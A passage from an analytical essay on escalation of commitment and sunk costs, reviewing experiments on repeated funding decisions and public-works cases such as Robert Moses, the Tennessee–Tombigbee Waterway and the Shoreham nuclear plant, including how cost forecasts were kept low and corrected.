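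Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to replicate the finding in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment* (2021). They followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible but did not obtain the original effects. They then ran a second experiment that made participants more accountable. A public database of replications records the attempt as a failure overall. Asking approvers to explain their reasoning may leave a useful record of the forecasts they relied on, but there is little evidence that it makes them stop sooner.

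## Experiments in which people face one request after another

Most of the experiments described so far ended after a single decision. An approver who pays by instalments decides repeatedly, often with more bad news each time, and might become more committed or learn to stop. Researchers who have followed people through a series of decisions agree that many continue after the first setback, but they have found different patterns in later decisions.

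### Five requests for the radar plane

*The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* (Jackson, Howes and colleagues, 2018) extended Arkes and Blumer's radar plane problem to five funding decisions. Each of 110 American undergraduates played a vice president at a high-technology manufacturer and began by investing between $5 million and $10 million. Before each of the four later decisions, they read that the project was still unfinished and needed more money. They could then abandon it or authorise another sum within a set range.

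In a curve fitted to the answers, the share continuing falls from about 98 percent at the first of these four choices to 68 percent at the last. Jackson and colleagues also describe 68 percent as the share of students who never abandoned the project. That is correct only if the curve shows a share of everyone who started. If it shows a share of those who still had a project to fund, and the odds of continuing fell at a steady rate, about 54 percent paid all five instalments. Either way, more than half of the students funded the project to the end.

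The next table shows how much the students were predicted to give if they continued. The share of the range is 0 percent for the smallest permitted sum and 100 percent for the largest.

| Decision | Range offered | Predicted share of the range | Predicted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5–10 million | 26% | $6.30 million |
| 2 | $3–6 million | 15% | $3.45 million |
| 3 | $2–5 million | 8% | $2.24 million |
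| 4 | $4–7 million | 4% | $4.12 million |
| 5 | $1–4 million | 2% | $1.06 million |

The students became less generous within each range, but the minimum determined most of what they paid. The predicted sum nearly doubled between the third and fourth decisions because the minimum rose from $2 million to $4 million. Keeping the project going through all five rounds cost at least $15 million, and a student who gave the predicted sum every time would have spent $17.17 million. An approver who always grants the minimum may feel strict while still paying for almost everything the requester needs.

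The last two percentages are doubtful because Jackson and colleagues recoded every choice of the minimum as 5 percent of the range before fitting the curve. The students' recoded answers therefore could not have averaged 4 or 2 percent. The decline is clear, but its size in the final rounds comes from the shape of the fitted curve.

The students also rated their confidence and anger after each decision. Confidence fell by about 0.2 points per decision on a seven-point scale, and anger rose by about 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Each extra point of confidence after one decision raised the odds of continuing at the next by about 30 percent, though the estimate was only just statistically significant. Anger did not predict who would stop, so an approver's irritation at one request may be a poor guide to whether they will refuse the next.

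The students had no money at stake, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that people may take more risks with money that isn't theirs. They add that a company manager is usually spending other people's money too. No group faced the same requests without any earlier spending, which is a more serious limit for the question of sunk costs. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the students continued because of what they had spent, because they thought the plane was nearly finished, or because they still believed in it.

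### Whether commitment fades

Jackson and colleagues summarise two older experiments that had different results after the first setback. Staw and Fox (1977) found that people invested heavily in a failing venture at first, less at the second decision and significantly more at the third. McCain (1986) followed people through ten decisions and found that they escalated at the first decision after failure and then cut back.

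The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because McCain measured escalation as a difference between two groups. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay that collects extracts from this research, quotes McCain's conclusion that people with a lot of choice over the investment gave more than people with little choice, but only in the early stages. Those in the high-choice group who had escalated then quit sooner than comparable people in the low-choice group. If responsibility makes an approver more generous, as the previous section suggested, the extra generosity may not last. McCain considered the findings consistent with those of Staw and Fox, since both pointed to an early stage of escalation followed by a different stage.

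The rise at Staw and Fox's third decision is harder to explain. It came at the end of their experiment, so they could not see whether it would last. The options for stopping may have contributed. Their participants could invest nothing but could not formally end the project, whereas McCain's could quit after the third decision and Jackson and colleagues let theirs abandon the project from the second decision on. People who invest nothing in a project that remains open may only be waiting, since they can still put in more money later, which they could not do if they had cancelled it.

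McCain also found that the chance of quitting, among people who were still investing, fell over the course of the experiment, whereas it rose in the curve from Jackson and colleagues. McCain took the fall as evidence that people were learning about the investment, but a change in who remained could produce the same pattern. If the people most willing to stop leave early, those left after several rounds will be unusually persistent. This sorting has more time to take effect over ten decisions than over four. Average spending can then fall even while a small group keeps funding almost every request.

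Escalation also depends on how clearly each result shows that the project is failing. In *Hysteresis and Uncertainty*, Bragger, Bragger and colleagues (1998) had 155 students decide repeatedly whether to invest up to $10,000 in marketing a pharmaceutical product. Everyone saw two profitable results, followed by twelve that averaged a loss of about $5,000. For half the students, most of the losses were close to that average, while for the others the results ranged from a loss of $11,700 to a profit of $1,700. The students with the more variable results took longer to quit, invested more often and spent more in total.

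Their delay may have been reasonable. Economists call staying in a market after profits have fallen below costs one form of hysteresis, and it can be sensible if conditions may improve and returning later would be expensive. An investor also learns less from a single loss when results usually vary widely. But the average loss was the same in both groups, so the students who waited paid more to learn that they were losing money.

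Half of the students could buy a summary of past results and future conditions before each decision. They quit earlier and invested less than students who could not. Bragger and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Conlon and Parks in which prompting people to request information reduced escalation even when they never received it. Approvers might therefore benefit from having to ask what has changed since the last instalment, although a requester who answers can still mislead them.

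People do not always treat unsuccessful spending as progress. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes an experiment by Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) in which participants decided whether to keep drilling for oil. Money already spent on dry wells did not make them more willing to drill, probably because each dry well was a clear sign that the next might be dry too. Money spent on a half-built plane or power station, by contrast, can be presented as a step towards the finished product.

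The explanation for a setback can also affect how much people invest afterwards. In a 1978 experiment by Staw and Ross, described in a passage the essay quotes from Staw's later review, people invested more when the cause was outside the programme and unlikely to continue than when it was a lasting problem within the programme. This is reasonable if the explanation is true. But a requester can describe every setback as a separate piece of bad luck, and an approver who considers each request on its own may never notice how many there have been.

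Together, these experiments suggest that clear, repeated bad results encourage people to stop, while noisy results and plausible excuses delay stopping. This may explain why people learn to stop in some sequences and continue in others. That it explains Staw and Fox's result is still a conjecture, because the older experiments differed in several ways at once.

### Mental budgets

People may also stop because they have spent as much as they meant to. In *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, Heath (1995) proposed that people set a mental budget, an informal spending limit for a particular purpose, and count their spending against it. They tend to stop when the budget is used up, even if the next payment would be worth making, and to go on when they have set no budget or cannot easily track the total.

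In Heath's account, past spending also affects decisions, but it often makes people more likely to stop. Stopping for this reason can be as much of an error as continuing because of sunk costs. A person who refuses to pay $50 for a certain return of $80 because the budget has run out gives up $30.

Heath used this reasoning to criticise experiments in which Brockner and Rubin gave people money to keep or spend on lottery tickets. Brockner and Rubin had taken a long run of purchases as evidence of a sunk-cost effect. But if each ticket is worth more on average than it costs, a person who wants to maximise expected winnings should spend everything. In a game with a $10 prize, people spent an average of $3.82. Heath calculated that by the time the average person quit, the expected benefit of another payment was three times what it had been at the start, so these people may have stopped too soon.

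A budget helps little with the invented project from the first section. A limit set at the original forecast of 80 has the same weakness as a review held at that point, because by then finishing is worth the remaining cost. A limit works much better against the requester who reports at every request that 80 remains, since the approver stops paying after four instalments of 20. But the same rule would also end the research project whose honest forecast never shrinks, where each payment of 20 has an expected return of 25. A budget protects an approver who cannot tell these two projects apart, but it sometimes stops the good one.

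Heath's finding applies most directly to small instalments because they make the total harder to track. An approver can immediately compare one request for 80 with the budget, but has to add up forty requests for 2, perhaps over several months and alongside requests for other projects. None of the forty exceeds the budget on its own. If the requester also asks for staff time or the use of equipment, the approver has to convert these into money before calculating the total.

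An approver's budget can also look strict without limiting the total spent on the project. A rule that accepts any request below 25 will let through all eight instalments of the invented project, and any number of further instalments of that size. Replacing the old limit with a new baseline has a similar effect, because the approver then counts against a larger budget.

Making the total easy to see should help most if it is done early. McCain reports that in an experiment by Brockner and colleagues, drawing attention to costs reduced people's persistence early on but had little effect later. An organisation that waits until a project is in trouble to add up the instalments may therefore gain little. The total should appear beside the original limit from the second request onwards.

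Some psychologists instead use mental accounting to explain the sunk-cost effect itself, supposing that people open a mental account for a project and dislike closing it at a loss. If so, people should persist less when they can't track their spending, because they won't see how large the loss is. Both processes could operate at once, with a visible total making some people stop at their budget and others try harder to recover the loss. An organisation that displays the total should therefore also show the forecast cost to complete, and ask the approver to base the decision on that forecast.

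### Agreeing to something small first

An earlier approval can affect a later one even when the first request took almost no effort to grant. In the foot-in-the-door effect, people who have granted a small request become more likely to grant a larger one. Freedman and Fraser (1966) found that California householders who had answered a few questions about household products were more likely to agree, days later, to let a team of men into their homes to inventory such products.

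The effect is weaker and less reliable than its fame suggests. A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found that the average effect was small. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* describes the conditions that are supposed to produce it. People should feel free to refuse and have no outside reason to agree. How demanding the requests are, whether they help others and how much time passes between them also matter. Studies have not consistently replicated the broader effect, in which a freely chosen first act leads to a related second one.

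These conditions do not fit an approver in an organisation well. A budget officer who approves a first instalment has an obvious outside reason for doing so, since approving requests is part of the job. The approval need not suggest to the officer, or to anyone else, that the officer is personally devoted to the project. The effect may be stronger for a volunteer or a founder's friend who grants a small favour and is later asked for a larger one.

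A requester may also get a similar result just by being polite. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* compared strategies a robot could use to persuade a person to move out of its way. A foot-in-the-door request produced 46 percent compliance, about the same as the average for the other friendly strategies. Nearly every strategy worked better than none, so comparing the foot-in-the-door request only with no strategy would have made it look more distinctive than it was.

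The low-ball effect is closer to a project with a low forecast, because the requester gets agreement on attractive terms and then reveals everything the request involves. Cialdini and colleagues (1978) asked students to take part in a psychology experiment. Some learned that it began at seven in the morning only after they had agreed. These students were more likely to agree, and to turn up, than students who knew the time from the start. Burger and Caputo (2015) concluded from a meta-analysis of later studies that the procedure increases compliance.

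A foot-in-the-door requester follows one request with a larger one, whereas a low-ball requester worsens the terms of a request the other person has already accepted. A contractor who wins approval for a $2 million study and then asks for $50 million to build resembles the foot-in-the-door requester. A contractor who wins approval for a $50 million building and then says it will cost $80 million resembles the low-ball requester.

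Neither is a sunk-cost effect, because neither requires the person to have spent anything they might want to recover. The students who agreed to the early-morning experiment had lost nothing when they learned the starting time. They could have been keeping their word, avoiding embarrassment or acting on an intention they had already formed. In a real project, the approver has usually made a promise and spent money by the time the price rises, so it is hard to separate the influence of the promise from that of the spending.

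An experimenter could separate any sunk-cost effect from any effect of having said yes by refunding the first instalment before making the second request. The sunk-cost effect should then disappear, while the other should remain. Handing the second decision to somebody new would test the reverse, since that person never agreed to the first request but the organisation has still spent the money.

The distinction matters for the approver as well. Someone who is worried about sunk costs can leave past spending out of the comparison, but that doesn't protect against a low ball in which the price rises before any money has been spent. A better protection is to treat a large price rise as a new proposal and ask whether the project would have been approved at the new figure. Once work has begun, though, the approver should ask that question about the cost to complete.

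### When continuing counts as doing something

Payments can also continue without repeated requests. For example, a support contract or subscription may renew automatically unless somebody cancels it. *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* (Feldman and Wong, 2018) reports four experiments in which people were more inclined to escalate when the wording presented continuing as action and stopping as inaction than when it presented them the other way round. One might expect the opposite, with people escalating more when continuing is the passive option.

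The difference averaged 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.53. If the answers were normally distributed, the average person in the group more prone to escalate would exceed about 64 percent of the other group. *Wronging Past Rights*, a paper on sunk costs in moral judgment, gives the example of the stealth plane project, which more people end when the wording presents ending it as taking action.

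Feldman and Wong's explanation is that bad news makes people want to do something. In *Why Bad News Compels Us to Take Action*, from the Association for Psychological Science, Feldman adds that people may want to act even if the action isn't relevant to the problem. Either paying another instalment or closing the project down can satisfy that wish, and the wording helps determine which feels like a response to the bad news.

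This implies that when an approver sees bad results and actively considers a contract, stopping should be easier if the contract renews automatically than if it lapses unless the approver signs for another year. Cancelling is the obvious way to act on a contract that will otherwise renew. But Feldman and Wong's participants were all asked to make a decision, whereas a real contract can renew without anyone looking at it, and then its wording has no effect.

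An organisation could try to avoid both problems by requiring a decision at each renewal and describing both options as actions. The approver would choose between paying for another year and closing the contract to free the money for other uses. It is uncertain whether this would reduce escalation, since Feldman describes testing the framing in everyday situations as the next step.

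## Public works begun on low estimates: Robert Moses and the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway

In the experiments, a researcher decided what the approver was told before each request. In public works, the requester usually supplies the cost forecast, and some have deliberately kept it low. One was Robert Moses, an unelected official who controlled New York's parks, bridges and highways for about four decades.

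In *The Power Broker* (1974), Robert Caro describes how Moses would tell legislators about only a fraction of a project's cost, spend the first appropriation on construction and then come back for the rest. He quotes Moses as saying, "Once you sink that first stake, they'll never make you pull it up." Legislators who refused would have to explain a useless, half-built structure to voters. If they complained that Moses had misled them, they would be admitting that they had approved the project without checking it. Even legislators who ignored sunk costs might approve the rest of the money to avoid this embarrassment.

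Moses could also start on partial funds without hiding anything. In the mid-1930s, lenders would put up only about $3.1 million for the Henry Hudson Bridge between Manhattan and the Bronx, enough for a single deck. Moses had the engineers make the structure strong enough to carry a second, and the bridge opened in December 1936. Traffic was heavy, so he was able to borrow about $2 million more for an upper deck, which opened in May 1938. The lenders were in a much better position than Caro's legislators, because the lower deck earned tolls on its own and they could see how many drivers were paying before lending more.

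Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, defended starting public works on low estimates in a 2013 newspaper column, after a new bus and rail terminal had gone about $300 million over budget. He wrote that everyone had known the original estimate was too low, and that the first budget for a civic project is "really just a down payment". He argued that people would never approve anything if they knew the real cost. He advised starting to dig and making the hole so big that the city would have to find the money to fill it.

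### A canal paid for one year at a time

The Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway shows how such a project looks to the approver, in this case Congress, which voted money each year for work managed by the US Army Corps of Engineers. The waterway is a 232-mile barge route from the Tennessee River to Demopolis, Alabama, where it joins an older waterway that runs another 217 miles to the port of Mobile. Congress authorised it in 1946, but in 1951 the House Appropriations Committee judged it economically unsound, and the plan lay dormant for much of the next two decades. According to the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway Development Authority's *History*, President Nixon put the first $1 million for construction in the 1971 budget, and a lawsuit then delayed the work until December 1972.

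The next table shows the Corps's estimates of its own share of the cost over time. They come from *To Continue Or Halt The Tenn-Tom Waterway?* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress. Other federal agencies and the states were to pay about $180 million more.

| Budget for fiscal year | Estimated total, $ million | Rise since previous estimate | Multiple of 1971 estimate |
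|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 323 | – | 1.0 |
| 1973 | 386 | 20% | 1.2 |
| 1974 | 465 | 20% | 1.4 |
| 1975 | 623 | 34% | 1.9 |
| 1976 | 815 | 31% | 2.5 |
| 1977 | 1,360 | 67% | 4.2 |
| 1978 | 1,410 | 4% | 4.4 |
| 1979 | 1,410 | 0% | 4.4 |
| 1980 | 1,530 | 9% | 4.7 |
| 1981 | 1,750 | 14% | 5.4 |
| 1982 | 1,780 | 2% | 5.5 |

An approver who compared each figure only with the one before would have been seriously alarmed in only one year. Inflation explains much of the growth. The Corps added $1.327 billion between 1971 and 1981, before it began to allow for future price rises, and attributed $882 million of that to inflation and about $361 million to design changes. Without inflation, the cost would still have more than doubled.

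The rising cost of the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway might have alarmed Congress sooner if the Army Corps of Engineers had reported its latest estimates. In late 1974 contractors were bidding 42 percent above the Corps's estimates for construction and 69 percent above them for dredging. On 4 December the Corps's Mobile office sent its superiors a new total of $1.159 billion based on those prices. The Corps nevertheless reported $815 million to Congress in January 1975. It repeated that figure at three hearings between February and July, while its staff were producing estimates of $1.23 billion to $1.4 billion. Congress did not formally receive a figure above $1 billion until January 1976.

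The Corps used the lower figure, $815 million, in January because it came from the usual method, headquarters had little time to check the new one before the budget deadline, and the Chief of Engineers thought the high bids at one lock were unrepresentative. GAO could not conclude that the Corps had been wrong to report $815 million then, but found that it could have warned Congress that the figure might be low and had "ample opportunity" to correct it in the following months.

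### The ratio on remaining costs

The Corps normally recommended a project only if its benefits exceeded its costs. It put the ratio of benefits to costs at 1.6 in 1971 and at 1.08 in 1976, after a new study by the consultants A. T. Kearney. In 1980 it began reporting a ratio of remaining benefits to remaining costs, which was 2.5 that year and 3 in early 1981. This second ratio is the right one for deciding whether to continue, but it tends to rise as work proceeds, even if the canal becomes no more useful.

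The ratios also depended on the interest rate used to convert future benefits into present values. The law fixed the rate for this canal at 3.25 percent, while the rate for new studies was 7.125 percent. At a hearing in August 1980, General John Morris, the Chief of Engineers, said the remaining-cost ratio was 2.5 at the lower rate and 1.3 at the higher one (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway*, 1980). The same proportional reduction would have lowered the 1976 ratio for the whole canal from 1.08 to about 0.56.

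The Corps had a good argument for a low interest rate. Its benefit figures left out future inflation, so the rate should too, and much of the 7.125 percent rate was compensation for inflation. But Morris also gave the senators a benefit-cost ratio of 7.8, which assumed that benefits would rise with 5 percent annual inflation but still used the 3.25 percent rate. That ratio was far too high by the Corps's own rule that inflation should be included in both the benefits and the rate, or in neither.

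Canal supporters mixed sound and unsound arguments for continuing. Senator Bennett Johnston, who chaired the hearing, accepted that reasonable people might disagree about starting such a project. But with almost a billion dollars invested, he did not see how a "fair-minded person" could want to stop it. He also pointed out that only $700 million was left to pay. Senator John Stennis of Mississippi found it unthinkable to turn a half-built project into a junk heap rather than pay the remaining half of its cost.

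Johnston reached the billion by starting with the $867 million the Corps had obligated, adding $130 million for ending contracts and restoring the land, and subtracting $30 million for land sales. But the government would pay the $130 million only if it stopped the project, so that money was not a sunk cost. Avoiding that expense was a legitimate reason to continue, separate from the money already spent.

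In the Senate debate of November 1981, Senator Denton called terminating the project after an investment of $1.1 billion "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer, who quote this and a similar remark by Senator Sasser, concede that the senators may have had other motives, but infer that both thought past spending was the most persuasive argument available. Even GAO asked whether saving about $600 million was worth losing almost all of the $1.1 billion invested, though it then compared the benefits that Congress could expect with and without completion.

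Local benefits were another possible motive for finishing the canal. According to an account from San José State University, taxpayers throughout the country bore the cost, while the benefits went to workers and businesses in the constituencies of powerful politicians. One of these politicians, Representative Jamie Whitten, chaired the House Committee on Appropriations, whose support the Corps needed for all its projects. Whitten and Stennis could have wanted the canal finished without making any mistake about sunk costs.

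### Three close votes

Opponents in Congress came close to cutting off the waterway's funding. In 1980 the House voted 216 to 196 against an amendment to cut $200 million from the canal (League of Conservation Voters, *Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway (1980)*). In July 1981 it voted 208 to 198 against a cut of $189 million (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 147*). That November the Senate voted 48 to 46 against prohibiting further funds (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > Senate > Vote 353*).

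By March 1981, refusing more money for the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway would have meant breaking many contracts. The Corps had obligated about $981 million but counted $1.4 billion as committed, because it included payments due in later years on contracts it had already signed. Congress still decided each year whether to continue, and GAO estimated that stopping then would save more than $600 million even after termination costs. But the Corps had made stopping more expensive by signing contracts that ran beyond the money Congress had voted so far.

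Funding a project year by year can raise its cost. GAO's *Inland Waterways* (2018) reports that the Corps has to split contracts into pieces when it receives only part of a project's funding each year. Corps officials expected this to add $229 million to the cost of one project. Approving the full sum at once would avoid that waste, but Congress would lose its yearly chance to stop the project.

The two sides also disagreed about where the project ended. The older waterway south of Demopolis could not carry all the traffic that the Corps forecast for both routes, and enlarging it would cost another $960 million, including future inflation. The Corps had assumed this enlargement when it calculated the ratio of 1.6 in 1971. After a 1974 court ruling on a different project, the Corps concluded that it needed new authority from Congress for the enlargement, and removed the enlargement's costs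 and benefits from its analysis. Morris told the senators that the canal would pay without the enlargement.

GAO agreed that Congress could refuse the enlargement, but warned that completing the canal might be "sowing the seeds" for it. The League of Conservation Voters' *Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway (1981)* put the saving from stopping at $1.6 billion, which is roughly GAO's $600 million plus the cost of the enlargement. An approver should ask for the cost of everything needed to obtain the promised benefits, because a requester can lower an estimate by leaving the last part of the work to a future project.

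### A quarter of the traffic

The Corps finished the canal in December 1984, at a cost of nearly $2 billion. Three months earlier, MarineLink (1984) reported that the Corps still expected 28 to 30 million tons of cargo in the first full year. Traffic peaked at about 8 million tons a year, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway*, and averaged 7.2 million over a decade, according to Alabama Daily News. The Commercial Dispatch, a Mississippi newspaper, recalls a prediction that traffic would grow to 99 million tons by 2035. Thirty-five years after the canal's dedication, The Waterways Journal reported an average of 7.9 million tons over a recent five-year period.

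Congress had evidence of problems with the traffic forecast before the 1981 votes. Kearney had made the forecast by interviewing about 1,000 companies and identifying 121 regular shipments that would be cheaper by canal. GAO checked 17 of the largest, which made up 63 percent of the expected navigation benefits. Companies should already have been making all 17 shipments by rail, road or other waterways, but nine had not happened. Those nine accounted for $59.6 million of the $77.5 million in annual benefits that GAO checked. Some companies had gone bankrupt or changed their plans, and regulations had restricted the use of high-sulphur coal.

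The Army replied that the study was a "snapshot in time" and that new shippers would replace those who dropped out. There was some basis for this, since coal exports were rising and GAO itself found coal companies outside the study that planned to use the canal. But GAO doubted that the replacements would exactly offset the losses, and thought the forecasting methods might have been too liberal.

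The Corps expected benefits of $136.9 million a year, including $116.6 million from navigation. If a quarter of the forecast traffic brings a quarter of the navigation benefits, the total falls to about $50 million a year, and the ratio of benefits to remaining costs falls from 3 to about 1. This rough calculation suggests that, with an accurate traffic forecast, finishing the canal in 1981 was close to break-even at the 3.25 percent rate and a clear loss at 7.125 percent. With the same forecast in earlier years, when there was more still to pay, stopping would have been the better choice at either rate.

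In the first section's invented project, the approver knew what the finished work was worth and was wrong only about its cost. Congress had poor forecasts of both for the waterway. By 1981 the estimate of the cost to complete it was fairly reliable, as GAO said, but this gave Congress little protection because the forecast benefits were nearly three times the true ones.

A 2009 Troy University study credited the canal with $43 billion of economic impact, a figure The Commercial Dispatch cites in arguing that the critics were wrong too. But economic impact normally includes all the activity connected with a project, even business that might otherwise have gone elsewhere. The Corps's own test was how much shippers would save, and by that test the lack of traffic is strong evidence against the canal.

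### Error or strategy

It takes more than one canal to show whether low estimates are usually honest mistakes. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl addressed the question by comparing the final costs of 258 transport projects with the forecasts made when the decision to build was taken, adjusted for inflation. The projects were in 20 countries and were worth about $90 billion. Costs exceeded the forecast in almost nine out of ten projects. The average overrun was 28 percent overall, 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads.

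Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl argued that honest technical errors should produce about as many overestimates as underestimates, and that forecasts should improve as engineers gain experience. In the projects they studied, underestimates outnumbered overestimates, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They also doubted that optimism could explain this, since professionals should eventually learn from so many disappointments. They concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, or lying, because planners and promoters gain from a low estimate if it gets their project approved.

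The figures do not establish that much, because honest errors can also produce overruns when approvers select projects by their estimates. Suppose several projects will each cost $100 million, and honest forecasters are equally likely to estimate $80 million or $120 million. If an approver accepts only estimates below $100 million, every approved project will have an estimate of $80 million and overrun it by 25 percent, although the forecasters as a group have no bias. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau developed this explanation in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (2013).

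Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) criticized the conclusion more sharply in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era*. They argued that the sample was not representative and that the study contained no direct evidence of lying. They also objected to measuring overruns from the decision to build, because governments often change a project after that date, and a higher final cost may then reflect a larger project.

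The size of a cost overrun depends heavily on the starting point used to measure it. The canal's 1982 estimate was 451 percent above the 1971 figure but only 31 percent above the 1977 one. In an earlier study of 276 Australian construction projects, Love and colleagues measured from the award of the contract and found an average overrun of about 12 percent.

Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied the same year in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. They defended measuring overruns from the decision to build, because approvers rely on the forecast made at that time. They accepted that changes of scope and unexpected complexity raise costs, but argued that the root cause of overruns is planners' failure to allow for them, whether through optimism or for political reasons. This position is more cautious than that of the 2002 paper, which emphasised lying.

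The reply is persuasive about measurement, because an approver needs to know how far the final bill is likely to exceed the forecast in front of them, including the cost of changes that nobody has yet proposed. But Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui are right that an overrun is no evidence of anyone's intentions. To establish intent, an investigator needs to know what the requester believed when making the forecast.

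Such evidence exists for the canal, but it is not conclusive. In January 1975 the Chief of Engineers could have sincerely believed that the high bids would not last. That is much less plausible by July, after six months of internal estimates above $1.2 billion. Any initial optimism had probably become reluctance to give Congress bad news, and an approver could not have noticed the change without seeing the internal estimates.

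### Commitment before the formal decision

Escalation may begin even before the decision to build. In *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance...*, Chantal Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010) studied two Dutch railways, the Betuweroute freight line and the high-speed line HSL-South. They found that lock-in, which they define as decision-makers' escalating commitment to an ineffective course of action, can begin before formal approval, when politicians have already settled on a project and stopped seriously considering alternatives.

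Estimates at this earlier stage are often lower. If the real decision relied on one of them, an overrun measured from the formal decision understates the true one. Lock-in can also raise the final cost, because decision-makers who no longer have an alternative in mind are likely to accept inefficient solutions when problems arise. But Cantarelli and colleagues chose two projects with large overruns and looked for their causes afterwards. Politicians may commit just as early to projects that finish on budget, and two cases cannot show how much difference lock-in makes.

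An approver can check for lock-in by asking when anyone last estimated the cost of an alternative. In the mid-1970s, Congress could have asked how much shippers would save if the government improved existing routes instead of building the canal. By 1981 the canal was already half paid for, so any alternative had to be weighed against only the cost of finishing it.

### Forecasting from similar projects

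If honest and dishonest forecasts both tend to be low, an approver can correct a forecast without deciding whether it is honest. In reference class forecasting, the forecaster collects completed projects of the same kind, works out how far each exceeded its estimate, and adds enough to the new estimate to reduce the risk of an overrun to an acceptable level. The idea comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people planning a task concentrate on its details and neglect how similar tasks turned out.

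Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004, using figures from Flyvbjerg and the consultants COWI. A rail project needed 40 percent added to its estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent to reduce the chance of an overrun to one in five. Reviewers soon applied the method to a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had added a contingency to their basic estimate of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. Adding 57 percent to the basic estimate gave £400 million.

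Edinburgh is an imperfect test because the city never built that line as planned. In 2014 it opened a single, shortened route for about £776 million, against a budget of £545 million for a longer one. A better initial forecast evidently did not prevent trouble with later budgets and contracts.

There is more direct evidence that the method improves forecasts. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) used data from real projects to compare it with common alternatives, including computer simulation of possible costs and projections from a project's progress so far. The method gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and duration. But Tim Neerup Themsen (2019) found it inaccurate for Denmark's railway signalling programme, a very large project with few close precedents. The method seems most useful for ordinary projects with many predecessors, but approvers may most want help with unusual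 projects.

Adding 57 percent to the canal's original estimate of $323 million gives about $507 million, still well short of the final cost even after allowing for inflation. Past averages can correct a typical underestimate, but an extreme one needs a further check as the work proceeds.

The choice of projects for comparison can also mislead. At the 1980 hearing, a senator asked about the Corps's record, and Morris supplied a list of other waterways and the traffic the Corps had expected when Congress authorised them. The list was in effect a reference class, and it seemed to show that the Corps was too pessimistic.

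| Waterway | Opened | Forecast, million tons | Carried in 1978, million tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama–Coosa | 1972 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Arkansas | 1970 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Black Warrior–Tombigbee | 1954 | 1.3 | 14.6 |
| Middle Mississippi | 1953 | 10.0 | 79.3 |
| Tennessee | 1948 | 15.3 | 31.6 |
| Gulf Intracoastal | 1944 | 9.7 | 84.4 |
| Upper Mississippi | 1940 | 9.0 | 69.0 |
| Illinois | 1939 | 7.5 | 37.3 |
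| Ohio basin | 1925 | 59.4 | 217.7 |

The older waterways had far exceeded their forecasts, but only after several decades of economic growth, and Morris acknowledged that the Corps had since improved the Ohio. The two newest had barely exceeded theirs. They were the better guide to a new canal's early traffic, and their results gave no reason to call the Corps conservative. Morris also told the Senate Committee on Appropriations that the Corps had closed some old waterways, but the list included none of them. A more careful comparison would have removed some false reassurance, but it would not have led anyone to predict that three-quarters of the traffic would never come, because even the two newest waterways had met their forecasts.

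Requesters may also adapt to the correction. A requester who expects the approver to add 57 percent can cancel out the increase by cutting the basic estimate by 36 percent. The approver therefore needs to keep each requester's original forecasts and final costs, and update the correction from them. This is easier with a requester who returns often, as an AI agent might, than with a city that builds one tram line in a generation.

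## Two nuclear plants funded in stages: Shoreham and Vogtle

Congress could stop the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway by refusing the next year's money. A state commission often has less control over a power plant. An American electricity company typically raises the money itself, spends it on construction, and asks the commission to let it recover the cost from customers. If the commission refuses, the company may continue the work at its shareholders' expense.

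Two nuclear projects under this kind of system ended in opposite ways. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) completed the Shoreham plant in New York, then gave it up before it sold any electricity. In Georgia, four utilities finished Vogtle units 3 and 4, although the state commission's staff had advised cancelling them unless the terms changed.

### Shoreham's rising estimates

Barry Staw, who ran the 1976 investment exercise, later studied Shoreham with Jerry Ross because almost all research on escalation had dealt with individuals rather than organisations. Ross and Staw report in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993) that the plant's cost rose from an estimated $75 million to over $5 billion in 23 years. The next table shows the steps in between. Most of the figures come from the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996). Those for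 1976, 1977 and 1980 come from the magazine RAIN (1977), the National Regulatory Research Institute's *Construction Cost Overruns in Electric Utilities* (1980) and a newspaper report by Mazza (1980).

| Year | Estimated total, $ million | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–66 | 65–75 | – |
| 1967 | 124 | 1973 |
| 1969 | 217 or 261 | 1975 |
| 1973 | 560 | 1977 |
| 1976 | 969 | 1979 |
| 1977 | 1,188 | 1980 |
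| 1980 | 2,200 | – |
| 1983 | 3,400 | Essentially complete |
| Final cost | About 5,600 | – |

Sources disagree about some of these figures. The Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), which later took over the plant, gives the original estimate as $65 million and the final cost as nearly $5.5 billion. For 1969, the Comptroller gives $217 million and the National Regulatory Research Institute gives $261 million.

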